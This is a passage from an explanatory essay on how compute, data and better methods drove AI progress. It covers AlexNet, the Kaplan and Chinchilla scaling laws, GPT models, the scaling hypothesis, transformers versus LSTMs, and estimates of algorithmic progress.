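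*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winning design, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters now called AlexNet. Researchers had trained small convolutional networks in much the same way since the late 1980s. Krizhevsky trained this one on two consumer graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Training took five or six days and about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures. A fast desktop computer of the late 1990s, doing a billion operations a second, would have needed about 16 years.

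Like the theorem-proving program EQP, this case supports the necessity claim in the practical sense. It also fits the sufficiency claim, because the cards had been on sale for less than two years when the network won.

But AlexNet also needed data. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had released ImageNet in 2009, after recruiting thousands of people online to check its labels. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers would have memorised a small collection of pictures. AlexNet's rivals had the same pictures, so the dataset doesn't explain why it won, but without ImageNet the margin would probably have been much smaller.

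Several training techniques helped too. AlexNet's units passed positive numbers on unchanged and turned negative ones into zero, which in a small test made training about six times faster than with an older kind of unit. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. A new method, dropout, switched off half the units in some layers at random for each training example, so that the network couldn't rely on a few units always appearing together. Without dropout, the network overfitted badly. Brooks wanted to count human ideas like these, though none of them is about a particular object in the pictures.

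Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected their results to improve if they just waited for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets. Their view was close to Moravec's, except that they included data as well as hardware.

### The power law of 2020

To find out how much extra computing improves a language model, researchers needed a measure of performance that changes smoothly, and they use the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%.

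Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that

*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.050

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a fitted constant. They measured both in petaflop/s-days, and *C*₀ came to 3.1 × 10⁸. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and chooses the best model size for the budget.

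Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

A transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers. This is good evidence that carefully tuning a transformer's proportions helps little, but it comes only from variations on one design.

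Kaplan and colleagues knew the law couldn't hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss can't reach zero. They used a conflict between their formulas to estimate that the trend would break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at a loss of about 1.7, though the compute figure could be ten times too high or too low. They also had no solid theory of why the law held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, because their slopes vary with conditions.

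### Chinchilla and its correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any added compute to train a bigger model. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about five times the parameters and twice the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same amount of training compute.

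Their formula is

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from the limited training text. *A* and *B* set how large these two terms are, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

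For Chinchilla, which used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the compute, divided evenly, the model and the text each grow by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. Then

*L* = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

The total loss falls by only 4%, but the part that training can remove falls by 29%. Which percentage matters more depends on what the model gains from the last small improvements in prediction.

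The fitted values turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports a new fit to 240 of the original data points, and its values differ from the originals by far more than chance could explain. The mismatch with Chinchilla itself had been a warning sign. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the original values implied an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters, but DeepMind had relied on its other methods and built a model with 70 billion. The corrected values imply about 70 billion.

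*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a third set of values, fitted to the C4 collection of web pages with the two exponents forced to be equal. The table shows each set's predictions for the same two training runs.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
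| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| C4 web pages, 2023 | 1.87 | 520.8 | 0.35 | 1,488 | 0.35 | 2.02 | 1.97 |

The correction changes the predicted losses only slightly, but it leaves much less room for improvement. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the lowest possible loss by the original values, but only 0.16 above it by the corrected ones. The C4 figures aren't directly comparable with the other two, because some text is harder to predict.

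Researchers disagree about why Kaplan and colleagues gave such different advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to their use of unfinished training runs, which favoured large models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes it to their parameter count, which left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table makes up a large share of a small model. In tests on tiny models, changing the count was enough to reproduce both sets of advice, but changing the training schedule wasn't, so the second explanation has better experimental support.

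Kaplan's recommended proportions are no longer used, but Chinchilla's formula is. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits it to models of biological cells, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often break this rule deliberately, because it minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, to get a small model that was cheap to run.

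The formula is less reliable for runs much larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Kaplan's with Chinchilla's and has smaller errors on most of the runs held back for testing.

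### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models are the best-known example of scaling. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 to calculate its training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the other two models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Coherent paragraphs, crude summaries |
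| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | High scores on many professional and academic exams |

Compute grew about ten thousandfold in four years. At Moravec's rate, cheaper computing would have accounted for only a sixfold increase, so most of the growth had to come from other sources, mainly bigger budgets.

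GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and guessing gives 25%. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human ratings, though it said this had little effect on exam scores. It kept the model's design and data secret, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods or training text. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence for the effect of compute, because the two models had nearly the same design.

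GPT-4 provided a test that the earlier models hadn't. According to OpenAI's technical report, the developers accurately predicted its final loss soon after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also predicted how often it would solve programming problems, grouped by difficulty, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

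A company that can predict a large model's performance before training it takes much less risk when it pays for the training run. A successful prediction made beforehand is also better evidence than a curve fitted to old results. However, OpenAI left the 15 hardest of the 164 programming problems out of its forecast, and the hardest problems matter most for predicting when AI will reach human level.

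The report also described an ability for which extrapolating a simple trend would have given the wrong prediction. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on questions about whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered nearly all of the questions correctly.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3 had shown much more than its test scores suggested. He defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that, once researchers find a design that scales and can be applied fairly uniformly, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear as "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". Under the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, AI needs huge networks but researchers must still invent each major part.

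Branwen argued that a model learning to predict text first picks up which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. These bring large, quick reductions in loss, while later improvements are tiny because they correct rare mistakes. He estimated that always choosing "he" or "she" correctly, instead of guessing, reduces loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. But some of those rare mistakes are about whether a person is still alive, or whether ice cream in a freezer melts. He reasoned that a model can only remove them by learning the relevant facts and how to reason about them, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what people understand.

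He also explained why a network might learn rules instead of memorising examples. Memorising a few sums is easier than learning to add, but with enough varied text there are too many sums to memorise, and a general method becomes easier to learn. On this account, scale works only if the data are varied enough to make shortcuts fail.

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen recalled reading Moravec in the mid-2000s and finding it ludicrous that a fast enough computer would lead to the right algorithm. AlexNet made him less sure. He agreed that a perfect text predictor would be intelligent, but admitted that this argument had never convinced him on its own, because it didn't show that anyone could train one with a realistic amount of text and compute. He treated GPT-3 as the crucial test, because if scaling didn't work, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive.

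He came to think that compute comes first because researchers find good methods by trial and error. His example is the residual network, the design that later improved AlphaGo. He says a version of it appeared in 1988 and worked, but only at a scale too small to be useful, so researchers forgot it until 2015. The example supports Moravec's 1976 argument from experiment, but the case would be stronger with a count of old ideas that failed even when researchers had enough compute.

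Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures are in different units. The first is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the second figure's units, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. The correction arguably helps his case, since a smaller improvement in prediction brought the new abilities. He also asked what another fall of about 30% would bring, projecting a loss of 1.24 for a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. That projection is much more doubtful, because it extends a formula with no lower limit on loss far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected theirs to fail.

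### From lower loss to new abilities

When asked what abilities a larger model would gain, Branwen said he didn't know and that, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Test scores can't be derived directly from the scaling laws, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to predict larger models' scores by extending the trends in GPT-3's.

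A small drop in a model's loss can accompany a large gain on a specific task, such as arithmetic. OpenAI trained a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a thirteenth of the full model's compute. The smaller model got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got about 80%. The scaling law predicts that the same increase in compute lowers the loss by only 12%.

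In a 2022 paper on emergent abilities, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases, in which performance was near chance in small models and then rose quickly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from strict scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 95% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 81% of the time. The improvement looks more gradual when measured digit by digit.

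The reply explains many of the jumps but doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. People who use a model for sums need the whole answer to be correct, and for most useful work nobody knows how many steps have to go right or how reliable each step will be. Scaling laws therefore support the dating claim less than their accuracy suggests. They can turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of loss, but nobody has established what loss corresponds to human-level ability.

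Sceptics also struggled to predict what larger models would do. After GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that its successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and would stay weaker at abstract reasoning than at other tasks. GPT-4's exam results count against the first prediction.

### More data and a particular design

Some improvements that might be credited to compute alone also needed more text. Under Chinchilla's formula with the corrected values, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.89. Increasing compute a hundredfold, with the model and the text growing together, would bring the loss slightly below that. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating text up to about four times is nearly as good as having new text, but that the benefit eventually disappears. Moravec's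 comparison of computers with brains left out the need for data, and a forecaster who uses only chip prices is assuming that the supply of data will keep up.

Scaling laws also depend on how a model is built and trained. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The best model size and amount of training text grew with compute at about the same rates as Chinchilla's, but at any given compute budget, the best model was trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text and was correspondingly smaller.

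Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with the older LSTMs. Given the same text, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where prediction depends on more of the preceding text. Branwen thought that recurrent networks such as LSTMs would probably have worked too but cost much more to train. But his own hypothesis begins with finding a design that scales, and a scaling law fitted to one design doesn't show how hard that design was to find.

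## The transformer: new idea or better use of hardware

The language models behind the scaling laws were transformers, a design from 2017. People who put ideas first can call the transformer the invention that made scaling worthwhile, while those who put hardware first can reply that it was mainly a way to make fuller use of graphics chips. Both views are partly right, and researchers have begun to measure how much the design contributed apart from its speed.

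### How an LSTM reads

Before 2017, most language programs used recurrent networks, usually the LSTM (long short-term memory) that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next. At every token it computes two things for each number in the memory: a candidate replacement, and a gate *f* between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old number to keep. In one common version,

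new memory = *f* × old memory + (1 − *f*) × candidate

If the old number is 0.5, the candidate is −1 and the gate is 0.9, the new number is 0.35. The network then uses the memory to predict the next token.

Suppose one of these numbers records that the subject of a sentence is plural. With the gate at 0.99, 61% of the original value is left after 50 tokens, but only 0.5% is left with the gate at 0.9. The network also has to fit everything it will need later into a memory of fixed size.

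The memory after token 1,000 depends on the memory after token 999, so the network can't compute them at the same time. The correction step in training is also sequential, working back from the last token to the first. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra processors can't reduce the number of steps that must run in order.

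### How attention works

Attention lets the network fetch information directly from any earlier token. Researchers first added it to recurrent networks to recover information that the networks' memory had lost. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence but kept attention.

For each token, a transformer uses learned weights to make three lists of numbers. The query describes the information that would be useful at that position, the key describes what the token can supply, and the value holds the information itself. To score a pair of tokens, the network multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols,

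attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) × *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

For example, the word "he" in "Ana thanked Tom because he" might have scores, after the division, of 3 for "Tom", 1 for "Ana" and 0 for "thanked". Raising *e* to each score gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4% if we ignore the other words. The result for "he" therefore consists mostly of information about Tom.

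Within a layer, no token has to wait for another token's result. During training the whole text is already available, so a chip can compute all the scores at once. A mask hides later tokens so the network can't copy the answer. An average ignores word order, so the designers also added numbers that mark each token's position. Ordinary layers then process each token separately, and the model repeats this arrangement several times.

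The time saving applies to training and to processing a prompt. When generating text, a transformer produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does, but it has to compare each new token with a growing number of earlier ones. An LSTM does the same amount of work for every new token.

### Graphics chips and long texts

A graphics chip has thousands of small processors that perform the same operation on different numbers. Scoring every query against every key is a single multiplication of two large tables, which these chips do very well. An LSTM can also use all the processors if it reads many texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that memory limits how many long texts it can read at once.

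The number of pairs that attention compares grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling the length doubles the work for an LSTM but quadruples it for attention. For *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, an attention layer needs roughly *n*² × *d* operations and a recurrent layer *n* × *d*², so attention needs *n* ÷ *d* times as many. In the original transformer *d* was 512, so an attention layer needed about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but would need about 200 times as many for a book of 100,000. The first transformers translated single sentences, so this weakness hardly mattered.

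The larger of the two original transformer models scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation after training for 3.5 days on eight graphics chips. Google's earlier LSTM system had scored 24.6 with about the same estimated training compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from the training time and the speed of the chips, so a network that left processors idle would appear to need more calculation than it did. Their result shows that the transformer performed better for a given amount of time on the chips of the day, but not whether this was because it was a better idea or because it suited the hardware better.

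### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is neural networks. Most of their components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large multiplications they required, and much of the delay came from moving numbers to and from memory. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. So the kind of computing power matters as well as the amount, which is a problem for anyone who, like Moravec, measures it only in instructions per second.

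Hooker also gives capsule networks as a possible example of a method held back by hardware. They were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects, but they ran badly on graphics chips, though reasonably well on ordinary processors. She estimated that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips made for transformers could likewise hold back other kinds of language model that might eventually be better.

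The transformer certainly suited the available chips. But it won the hardware lottery in Hooker's sense only if it was otherwise no better than its rivals, and she admits that it's hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. One way to find out is to compare how many operations each design needs, regardless of how long they take to run.

### A gain that grows with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters to LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, training both on the same kind of web text. They measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, so leaving most of a chip idle did not count against an LSTM.

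The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance, was therefore larger at the lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues call a gain like this scale-dependent.

The gap grows because the slopes differ. In the table, the removable loss is the loss above 1.9, which Gundlach and colleagues took as the lowest possible on this text. The last column follows from the slopes.

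| Design | Slope | Extra compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | About 31,000 times |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 0.089 | About 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | About 1,700 times |

The two transformers differ by four later refinements, including better ways to mark positions and to keep numbers in a suitable range. These refinements barely change the slope. Multiplying their separate savings predicts a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that swapping a single old part into a modern network could make the part look worse than it was, just as a Model T engine may perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

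Extending the fitted lines gives a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues used a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Better ratios of model size to training text multiply that gain by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online forum post, describes a hypothetical in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only increased compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold over that period, anyone measuring progress against LSTMs would report a further tenfold improvement in methods, even though nobody had improved them since the switch.

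### From Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's

The factor of 3.7 comes from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice to put most additional compute into larger models. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, that advice gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens.

To estimate how much compute the mistake wasted, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula was true, calculated the loss of a model built to Kaplan's proportions, and worked out the least compute a well-proportioned model would need to match it. By their formula, the Kaplan model uses about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 times at 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. The waste grows because the two rules lead to increasingly different models as the budget rises. The mistake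 may have lasted until 2022 because it wasted little compute in smaller runs and finding it took many expensive ones.

The factor of 3.7 uses the original Chinchilla values and falls to a little over two with the corrected ones. It's also unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice. Still, Chinchilla's correction of that advice took hundreds of training runs but no new kind of network, which makes it a good example of Moravec's argument that computing power helps people find better methods by experiment.

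### Weak points in the estimate

The figure of 352 rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the budget assumed for 2023 is about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by a quarter in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives a total of 6,930, twice the figure in their current paper. Any estimate more exact than "hundreds of times" for the switch to transformers would be unreliable.

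The LSTM may also have been too weak a baseline, since it had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and got worse results at every size they tested. But their transformers gained layers as they grew, reaching 16, while the LSTM only became wider. Based on the model dimensions they give, well over 90% of the largest LSTM's parameters were in the table that turns tokens into numbers, which left only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The LSTM's correction step also reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers trained on stretches of 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years tuning transformers.

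An earlier study of speech found steeper slopes for transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for text, but several others found that a network's design has little effect on the slope. Another earlier estimate of the gain from the transformer is 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is lower than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

Their total could also be too low. They allowed a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 times at 10²⁰, both growing with scale. Counting operations also misses work that makes chips run faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of FlashAttention, which organises the attention calculation more efficiently and made some training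 runs three times faster. The post's author, who wrote it quickly and claims no expertise in training language models, also thinks methods for handling long texts deserve more credit.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

If LSTMs lost mainly because they suited the chips badly, they should recover once they can be trained in parallel. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, introduced a way to do this. It treats the memory at every token as an unknown in one large system of equations. The method starts with a guess for all the memories, replaces the equations with simpler linear ones, solves those together and repeats with the improved guess. Three iterations were enough. Solving the linear equations for 2,048 tokens takes about 11 rounds of parallel work, so the whole calculation takes about 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps. The parallel version ran up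 to 665 times faster than the step-by-step one.

They then trained four kinds of model with about 7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 9.16 and the transformer 9.55. Mamba2, a newer recurrent design with a simpler memory update, scored 8.62. The LSTM also did better than the transformer on two artificial tasks that require keeping track of information, but worse on some ordinary language tests.

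But the LSTM in this experiment was very different from the 1997 original. Danieli and colleagues simplified its memory so that the numbers in it no longer affected one another directly, which made the equations manageable. They also used it to replace attention in a transformer's stack of layers, and added parts from Mamba. So the experiment shows that attention is replaceable at this scale, but not that the older networks were as good as transformers all along.

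*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result in a larger comparison of 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can train in parallel, had a lower loss than a transformer at every budget tested. Its memory update needs less compute than attention, so the same budget can train a larger model, and the saving in compute grows with longer texts.

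Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, co-wrote the study, and some of his co-authors work at his company, NXAI, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study also compared against an ordinary transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 2, without mixture-of-experts layers. Even so, it covers budgets far beyond those of Gundlach and colleagues, and it suggests that their LSTM is a poor guide to what recurrent networks can do. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) offers another way to avoid step-by-step training and also finds that performance improves smoothly with size, though it tested this only on very simple children's stories.

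Hooker's explanation is therefore partly right. The old LSTM needed more operations as well as more time, so the chips weren't the only reason the transformer won. But attention may have been less essential than the transformer's other features, especially its deep stack of layers and parallel training. The successful recurrent models share those two features, and they also had to suit the same chips.

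### What the invention and the compute were each worth

If nobody had thought of the transformer and developers had kept using plain LSTMs, they would have needed 352 times as much compute to match the transformers of 2023, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so making up the difference would have taken roughly four more years. At Moravec's rate, cheaper computing alone would have taken nearly 13 years. A forecast based only on computing power could easily be wrong by that much because of one invention. The real delay would probably have been shorter, since people would have kept improving recurrent networks.

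Somebody who invented the transformer in the late 1990s could have performed 10¹⁵ FLOP in about 12 days on a fast desktop computer doing a billion operations a second. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gap of 7.9 times, which includes the later refinements, at roughly that scale. An eightfold saving is useful, but cheaper computers would have matched it within five years. The transformer would also have lost most of its speed advantage on a processor that ran its instructions largely one after another. People might well have forgotten it until they had better machines, as they did with other neural-network ideas.

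The transformer's history supports the sufficiency claim fairly well, but not completely. More compute would have achieved much less without a better design, but graphics chips had given researchers a strong reason to look for a parallel one, and several groups were looking. Vaswani and colleagues list three earlier systems, all based on convolution, whose designers were also trying to avoid step-by-step computation. If the transformer had not appeared in 2017, something similar would probably have followed within a few years.

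Altman's bet that an equally large improvement on the transformer remains to be found is harder to assess. He didn't claim to have found one, and in the remark Marcus quoted, he recommended using AI to look for it. If the new method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, it may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than existing designs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss such a method for lack of compute. Forethought is more hopeful, arguing that more compute makes good methods easier to recognise because even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, though someone would still have to think of building it. The search has been difficult so far. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that several changes to how transformers use their layers had lowered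 the loss at a given model size, but nobody had shown that any of them improved the slope.

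## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

The switch from LSTMs to transformers was one of many improvements. Researchers estimate their combined effect by asking how much compute it would take to get today's results with older methods.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss with the methods of 2020, but only 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP with those of 2022. The newer methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the newer methods, the model should be as good as one trained with the older methods and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is its physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If physical compute has also grown tenfold since 2020, effective compute has grown 40-fold. This assumes the gain is still 4 at the larger scale, which may not be true.

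### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more useful as methods improve:

*L* = *A* ÷ (*N* × *e*^(*nt*))^*α* + *B* ÷ (*D* × *e*^(*mt*))^*β*

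Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *n* and *m* are the rates at which developers get better at using parameters and text. If *e*^*m* were 2, training on a billion tokens would work as well as training on two billion had a year earlier. The team left out the lowest possible loss, *E*, because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data, and looked for the values that best fitted the results.

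Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (*N*) times the amount of training text (*D*), so the two improvements multiply. For example, using invented figures, if parameters become twice as useful every 24 months and text becomes twice as useful every 12 months, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed fell nearly threefold a year.

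A halving every seven and a half months, the estimate across several versions of the formula, gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. People often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the period the dataset covers. Ho and colleagues put the growth in physical compute since 2014 at about a millionfold, which makes effective compute 22 billion times larger. When they compared particular pairs of models, they credited compute with 60–95% of the improvement and methods with 5–40%.

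The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The team also looked for later models that matched the loss of an earlier one, and found that the compute needed had halved every 12 to 17 months. Over nine years, that would be roughly a 90- to 600-fold gain. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. The nine-year gain would be about 30-fold at 22 months and more than 10¹⁶-fold at 2 months, which is far too large to be plausible.

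The formula also assumes that every design improves with scale at the same rate. This is probably why Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7 times, while Gundlach and colleagues, who let the rate differ between designs, estimated it at 352 times.

### Whitfill's objection

Another assumption is that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is false, and that it could bias the result because developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work.

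Suppose a company with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest training run, while its rival needs a huge one to keep up. Anyone who compares the two models without knowing about the methods will conclude that scale matters little, and will attribute too much of the improvement over the years to the passage of time, which the formula treats as better methods. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest runs, the estimate of progress from better methods will be too low. Whitfill simulated both situations with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when better methods went with smaller runs and 16.5% when they went with larger ones, though the exact figures depend on how much companies differ.

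He thought the estimate might well be too high, because experiments with fixed methods give a *β* of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues had found about 0.04. Calculating the rate of improvement involves dividing by *β*, so the estimate could be nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn a 22,000-fold gain over nine years into a threefold one.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. The full correction is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold gain from replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer even in tiny models. But Whitfill is right more generally that records of what companies chose to do can't separate the effects of compute and methods as well as experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed.

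### Estimates from test scores

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles poorly predicts how well it does mathematics or writes programs. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

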